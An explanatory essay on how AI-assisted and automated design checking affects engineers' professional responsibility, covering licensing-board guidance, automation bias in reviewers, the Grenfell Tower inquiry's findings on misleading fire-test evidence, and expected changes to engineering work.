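Professional bodies have mostly told engineers that using AI does not change their responsibility. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025), in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, makes licence holders fully responsible "regardless of the degree of AI assistance" and requires detailed records, including the AI system's inputs and outputs. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) leaves the final decision with the engineer. *Professional Practice*, from the US structural engineering body NCSEA, compares an AI system's output to an intern's work, which the engineer has to validate.

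Signing a design is supposed to mean more than accepting blame for it. According to training slides from North Carolina's transport department (NCDOT, 2026), the state requires an engineer in *responsible charge* to have direct control over the work and full professional knowledge of it, to be able to reject or change it as it develops, and to be able to answer questions about it.

In an ethics case from NSPE, the US society of professional engineers, an engineer used AI-assisted software to create design documents and reviewed them "at a high level". The question was whether this was ethical. Under North Carolina's standard, this approach would be hard to defend if the engineer could not explain why a particular beam was the size it was.

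Several others share the work of approving a design, but that doesn't necessarily reduce the signing engineer's responsibility:

- **The checking engineer** answers for the independent check. A checker who only reruns the designer's software has not provided much of one.
- **The authority** decides whether to issue the permit. When Singapore's model checker finds a problem, the platform tells the architect or engineer to review the design and confirm that it complies before submitting it.
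- **The software supplier** may be liable for defects, depending on its contract and local law. None of the professional guidance above lets an engineer pass responsibility on to the supplier.

StateScoop reports that Los Angeles has also shifted some checking to the private sector, through a pilot that lets qualified architects certify their own plans. This saves the city time but removes an outside reviewer, so the architect's own check has to be better.

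Keeping responsibility with one person limits the benefit of generating designs faster, because that person still has to review each one. Suppose a proper review of a house takes eight hours. An engineer who works 160 hours a month can sign for 20 houses. If software produces 200 designs a month and the engineer signs them all, each gets 48 minutes. The engineer would be just as liable for all 200, but could hardly have full knowledge of them. Licensing boards could ask engineers how many designs they sign and how long they spend on each. The records North Carolina requires might help to show this.

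### How people review automated results

A human reviewer may also pay less attention once a computer has approved the plans. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people do a simulated flight task and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

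Comparable experiments with engineers and building plans are hard to find, so it is unclear how strong the effect would be for them. Plan reviewers should benefit from having more time than pilots, but reading many similar plans probably doesn't help them.

Relying on a tool can improve the review of the faults it checks for, but it can also make the reviewer less careful about the rest. Suppose a batch of plans has 100 faults, 40 of which the tool can check, and a reviewer working alone finds 90% of each kind, missing 10 in total. The tool finds 95% of the faults it can check, so a reviewer who trusts it for those misses two instead of four. But if seeing a page of passed checks makes the reviewer less careful, so that they find only 70% of the other 60 faults, they miss another 18. The review then misses 20 faults, twice as many as without the tool.

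The tool's report should therefore list what the tool did not check as prominently as what passed. Los Angeles could also plant faults in designs and show the report to only half the reviewers, to measure how it affects the number of faults they find.

### Test evidence and Grenfell Tower

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017. Kruiper et al. (2024), in *A platform-based Natural Language processing-driven strategy for digitalising regulatory compliance processes*, describe it as a major catalyst for efforts to digitalise building regulation in Britain. Software can help with badly organised rules and missing records. But the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report (2024) describes misleading evidence about the materials, a problem that no rule checker would have solved.

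The inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation. Celotex, which made insulation, added fire-resisting boards to the wall it used in a large fire test and did not mention them in its marketing. Arconic made the panels, which were folded into boxes called cassettes for Grenfell Tower. It knew from tests that the panels burned much more dangerously as cassettes than when riveted flat, but did not tell the body that certified them.

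Suppose a program checks whether the panels on a tall building have the required fire rating. It looks up the manufacturer's rating for the product, compares it with the rule and reports a pass. The program has no bug, and a formal proof could confirm that. But if the database has room for only one rating per product, it may have no way to record that a panel's shape affects its rating.

A better database would describe the whole tested wall, so that software could compare it with the wall in the design. This would catch honest mistakes, such as citing a test on riveted panels for a building with cassettes. It would not reveal boards that were in the tested wall but that the manufacturer left out of the description. To detect those, someone independent has to watch the test, or buy the product and repeat the fire test.

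Such retests do not need to cover every product. If 5% of fire ratings were false, retesting 60 randomly chosen products would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false rating. A large fire test is expensive, but its result can apply to thousands of buildings. Automated checking makes these retests more valuable because the software can accept the same false rating for every building that uses the product.

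### What changes for engineers

Some of the changes people predict for engineers have already begun, while others are still only expectations.

| Change | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Designers check plans before submitting them | Observed | Los Angeles owners and architects can upload drawings and correct them first |
| Engineers record how they used AI | Required in North Carolina | The licensing board's guidelines of July 2025 |
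| Officials audit the checking tool | Begun | Los Angeles officials say they are checking its accuracy |
| Engineers repeat fewer calculations by hand | Expected | The Los Angeles tool doesn't cover structural calculations |
| Reviewers spend more time on exceptions | Expected | Prediction by NBS |
| Juniors lose routine work they learn from | Expected | Economic models, with no measurements from permit offices |

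Checking during design is probably the most useful of these. An architect who learns on the first day that a bedroom is 21 metres from the door can move the door. Six months later, the same change might affect the stairs, the pipes and the neighbours' view. Imperfect checks can still help, as long as a later review catches what they miss.

NBS, a British company that publishes construction specifications, worked with Solibri and a building inspection firm to identify which clauses software could check. NBS expects assessors to spend the time they save on questions that need judgement. An authority could instead employ fewer assessors, and those questions would then get no more attention than before.

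The people who audit the tools will need to understand both the building code and the software. CDBB, a British centre for digital construction, has proposed automated checks with a full audit trail. For the escape route, the trail should record which version of the clause the program used, where it placed the points and which route it measured. An engineer could then find out why an apartment passed, which the researchers using Solibri often could not do.

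The loss of routine work is harder to fix. A junior engineer who has measured a hundred escape routes knows what a bad floor plan looks like, and may later need that knowledge to decide whether an unusual building is safe when none of the rules quite fit. An office could have juniors check 1 plan in 20 by hand before they see the software's result, then discuss every difference with a senior engineer. An office that handles 1,000 plans a year would give its juniors 50 to learn from, and would also find out how often its software is wrong.
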